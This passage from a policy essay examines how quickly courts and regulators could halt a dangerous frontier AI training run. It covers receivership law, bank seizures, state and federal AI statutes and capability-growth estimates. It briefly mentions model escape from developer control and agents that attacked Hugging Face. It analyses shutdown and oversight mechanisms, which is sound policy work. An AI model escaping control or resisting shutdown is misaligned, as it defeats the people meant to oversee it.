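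- whether the plaintiff has a valid claim and will probably win
- whether fraud is likely to defeat that claim
- whether property is in imminent danger of loss or of losing value
- whether milder remedies would be inadequate
- whether a receiver would do more good than harm

Much of this test concerns whether property is at risk of being lost, and a thriving developer's property is not, so the government would do better to present the receiver as a way to enforce the injunction. A federal judge did this in 2005, when he decided to put California's prison health care under a receiver because the state had failed for three years to carry out an order it had agreed to. Compared with those three years, 45 days is optimistic.

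### Legal control and working control

The appointment would give the receiver legal authority over the company's property, accounts and staff, but not necessarily working control, which means being able to stop the computers and knowing that they have stopped. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

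A receiver would first need access credentials. Engineers at a developer can start and stop jobs, change security settings and give other people access. If the receiver cancels everyone's access at once, nobody may be able to shut the run down cleanly or keep the company's public services working, but if engineers keep their access, one who opposes the takeover could undo it. FTX's new managers dealt with a similar problem by telling the banks to ignore the old signatories. A receiver could likewise ask cloud providers and data-center operators to take instructions only from the receiver.

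A mass resignation would be a much bigger problem for a receiver who wanted to keep the business going than for one who only wanted to stop training, because the company could hardly continue a complicated training run without its researchers. But the researchers might start again elsewhere, taking their knowledge and perhaps a copy of the model with them. Armstrong's case showed why a judge should order staff to hand over company records and passwords before they leave.

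A partly trained model is a set of files, and developers keep copies in several places for reasons such as backup and testing. A receiver can secure every copy listed in the company's records but cannot prove that no others exist. Resuming a large model's training takes an enormous number of specialized chips, so a stolen copy would mostly help someone who had access to such chips or was willing to use the model as it was.

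Foreign data centers would add the difficulty that Nexperia's new managers had in China. An American developer would still be in a weaker position than Nexperia's Chinese owner, because American judges could reach its executives and most of its money. But a host government that wanted the model might protect the data centers anyway.

A receiver would need experts to confirm that training had stopped. An idle data center uses much less electricity than a busy one, but high electricity use wouldn't prove that training was continuing, because the developer may be serving customers from the same building with the same kind of chips. The experts would have to check the records of which jobs had run on which machines, and whether those records were complete. Many people with the skills to do this are employed by AI developers or own shares in them, so a judge would have to look hard for someone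 neutral.

John Ray had a full team of advisers at FTX within six days, and adding that time to the fast estimate gives working control after about 18 days. If the order allowed the company's other computing to continue, checking compliance could take 128 days, as long as the supervised filtering at Napster, and the middle estimate would grow to about 286 days. The slow estimate has no obvious end, since Nexperia's head office still could not see its Chinese subsidiaries' financial records a year after the court suspended its chief executive.

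### How regulators took over a bank in a day

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank popular with technology companies, announced on March 8, 2023, that it had lost about $1.8 billion selling investments. The next day, customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion within eight hours. That was nearly a quarter of the bank's deposits, according to California's banking regulator, the DFPI (2023). By the close of business, the bank's cash balance was about $958 million below zero.

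On March 10 the DFPI's commissioner, Clothilde Hewlett, seized the bank without going to court. In the DFPI's two-page *Order Taking Possession of Property and Business* (2023), she found that the bank was short of cash, insolvent and operating unsafely, and treated each finding as sufficient grounds for seizure. The same day she appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a federal agency, as receiver.

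A federal law, *12 USC 191*, also lets the regulator of national banks appoint a receiver without prior notice or a hearing. The bank then has 30 days to sue. In 1947 the Supreme Court approved a similar seizure of a savings and loan association, partly because depositors might panic during an investigation.

Large financial companies that are not banks have somewhat more protection under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* sets out the procedure. Normally, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's governors and two-thirds of the FDIC's directors must first recommend a receivership. The Treasury Secretary then decides whether the company meets the legal criteria, such as being in default or in danger of it. If it does and its board consents, the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver. If the board does not consent, the Secretary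 files a sealed petition with the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

The company receives notice and may oppose the petition at a confidential hearing. The judge decides only whether the Secretary was "arbitrary and capricious" in finding that the company is a financial company in default or in danger of default. If the judge has not ruled within 24 hours of receiving the petition, the law grants it automatically. The company can appeal within 30 days, but no court may suspend the receivership in the meantime. If the judge rejects the petition, the Secretary can correct it and file again immediately. Anyone who recklessly reveals the proceedings faces up to five years in prison.

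Under this procedure a company cannot gain time by disputing most of the evidence, waiting for a slow judge or asking for a stay. The government would need one day instead of the 87 between the lawsuit and the receiver's appointment in the middle estimate. Directors also have less reason to resist, because Congress protected those who consent in good faith from liability to shareholders or creditors for doing so. The FDIC has closed hundreds of banks, so it has staff who know what to do on the first morning, but no American agency has comparable experience with data centers.

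Title II does not apply to AI developers, because it covers only companies that earn at least 85 percent of their revenue from financial activities. Congress could write a similar law with the same deadline, but it would have a harder time finding a trigger as measurable as insolvency. Hewlett could point to a negative cash balance, while an official who wanted to seize an AI developer would have to rely on test results and predictions that other experts might dispute.

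The speed also makes mistakes more harmful. The SEC's false account of an emergency at DEBT Box persuaded a skeptical judge who applied the strict test. A judge who had one day to rule and could reject only arbitrary findings would be less likely to catch such an error, and the company could not get a stay. A seizure law for AI would be safer if it allowed only a short halt at first and required a full hearing within days.

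### What the AI statutes authorize

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the most advanced AI models. None of them lets a court halt a training run on the ground that it is dangerous, and none mentions a receiver.

California's law, signed in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. They must tell the authorities within 24 hours about any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law provides for injunctions only to protect employees who report dangers. To get one, an employee needs to show only "reasonable cause" to believe that the company broke the whistleblower rules, and no court may stay the injunction during an appeal. If the legislature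 had applied those two rules to dangerous training runs, California would have one of the fastest procedures in the country.

However, the law preserves other legal remedies, which give the attorney general an indirect route to an injunction. A developer that ignores its own safety framework violates SB 53, and California's unfair-competition law allows injunctions against unlawful business practices. A judge could therefore order the company to follow its published framework. Whether that order would stop a training run depends on what the company wrote in the framework.

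New York's legislature first passed a stronger law, the RAISE Act. The original version let the attorney general seek injunctions and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to PYMNTS. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and the amended version became law in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million. The enforcement section published by the New York State Senate no longer mentions injunctions. The attorney general can still use an older statute to seek injunctions against businesses that repeatedly break the law.

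From January 1, 2027, the RAISE Act also forbids large developers to develop or operate an advanced model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers.

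Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* reports that the governor of Illinois signed the act on July 6, 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* has the same maximum penalties and $1,000 daily charge as New York's law, and adds independent audits of developers' compliance. Those audits could give a plaintiff in another case evidence from someone who had already examined the company.

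The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers, before they began training a model, to have a way to shut it down completely. This would have helped a court gain working control, because a judge can enforce an order more easily when the company has already built and tested a shutdown mechanism.

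Several federal proposals would give the government more direct power, but none appears to have become law by mid-November 2026. Representative Ted Lieu's bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, The News International reported. Unless it also covered training and testing, it would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would go furthest, permanently banning superintelligent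 AI and creating a Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which only a court, and no federal agency or official, could suspend a model's development or use. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, an independent evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The danger would have to be that a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control would kill or severely injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

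This draft would provide the legal basis that the government now lacks. It would also rule out a repeat of the export-control directive that Anthropic received in June, which is clearly in the company's interest. There is a reasonable argument for requiring a judge, since a federal court found in 2026 that the administration had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. But the published accounts mention no deadline for the judge, only one for the evaluator. Without a deadline for the judge, the government could win the right to sue quickly and still wait 106 days for a ruling, as it did in the Jupiter case.

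### The pace of AI progress

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, with length defined as how long a skilled person would need. Two 2026 estimates suggest that such task lengths are doubling about every four months. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gave 4.2 months for a stricter version of METR's measure that requires success 80 percent of the time, and Anthropic gave roughly four months in *When AI builds itself*.

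If task length doubles every 122 days, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/122) in d days. Over the 12 days of the fast estimate, it would grow by about 7 percent. Over the 158 days of the middle estimate, it would grow to about two and a half times its starting length, and by the time a receiver had working control, after 286 days, to about five times. The formula gives a factor of more than 15,000 for the slow estimate, but that period is too long for the trend to be a reliable guide.

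The measure has other limits. METR warned in May 2026 that its results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models could already do tasks of that length. The tasks are mostly in software and related technical work. A model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, and the trend could slow or speed up. The calculation also describes the best models in general, so it shows how far competitors might advance while one developer is in court.

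The length of the disputed training run may matter more. Training a leading model commonly takes a few months. If the run had three months left when the developer refused to stop it, then on the middle estimate it would end about a week before the injunction took effect. An order to stop training would then be useless, and the government would have to ask for one barring the company from using, releasing or copying the finished model.
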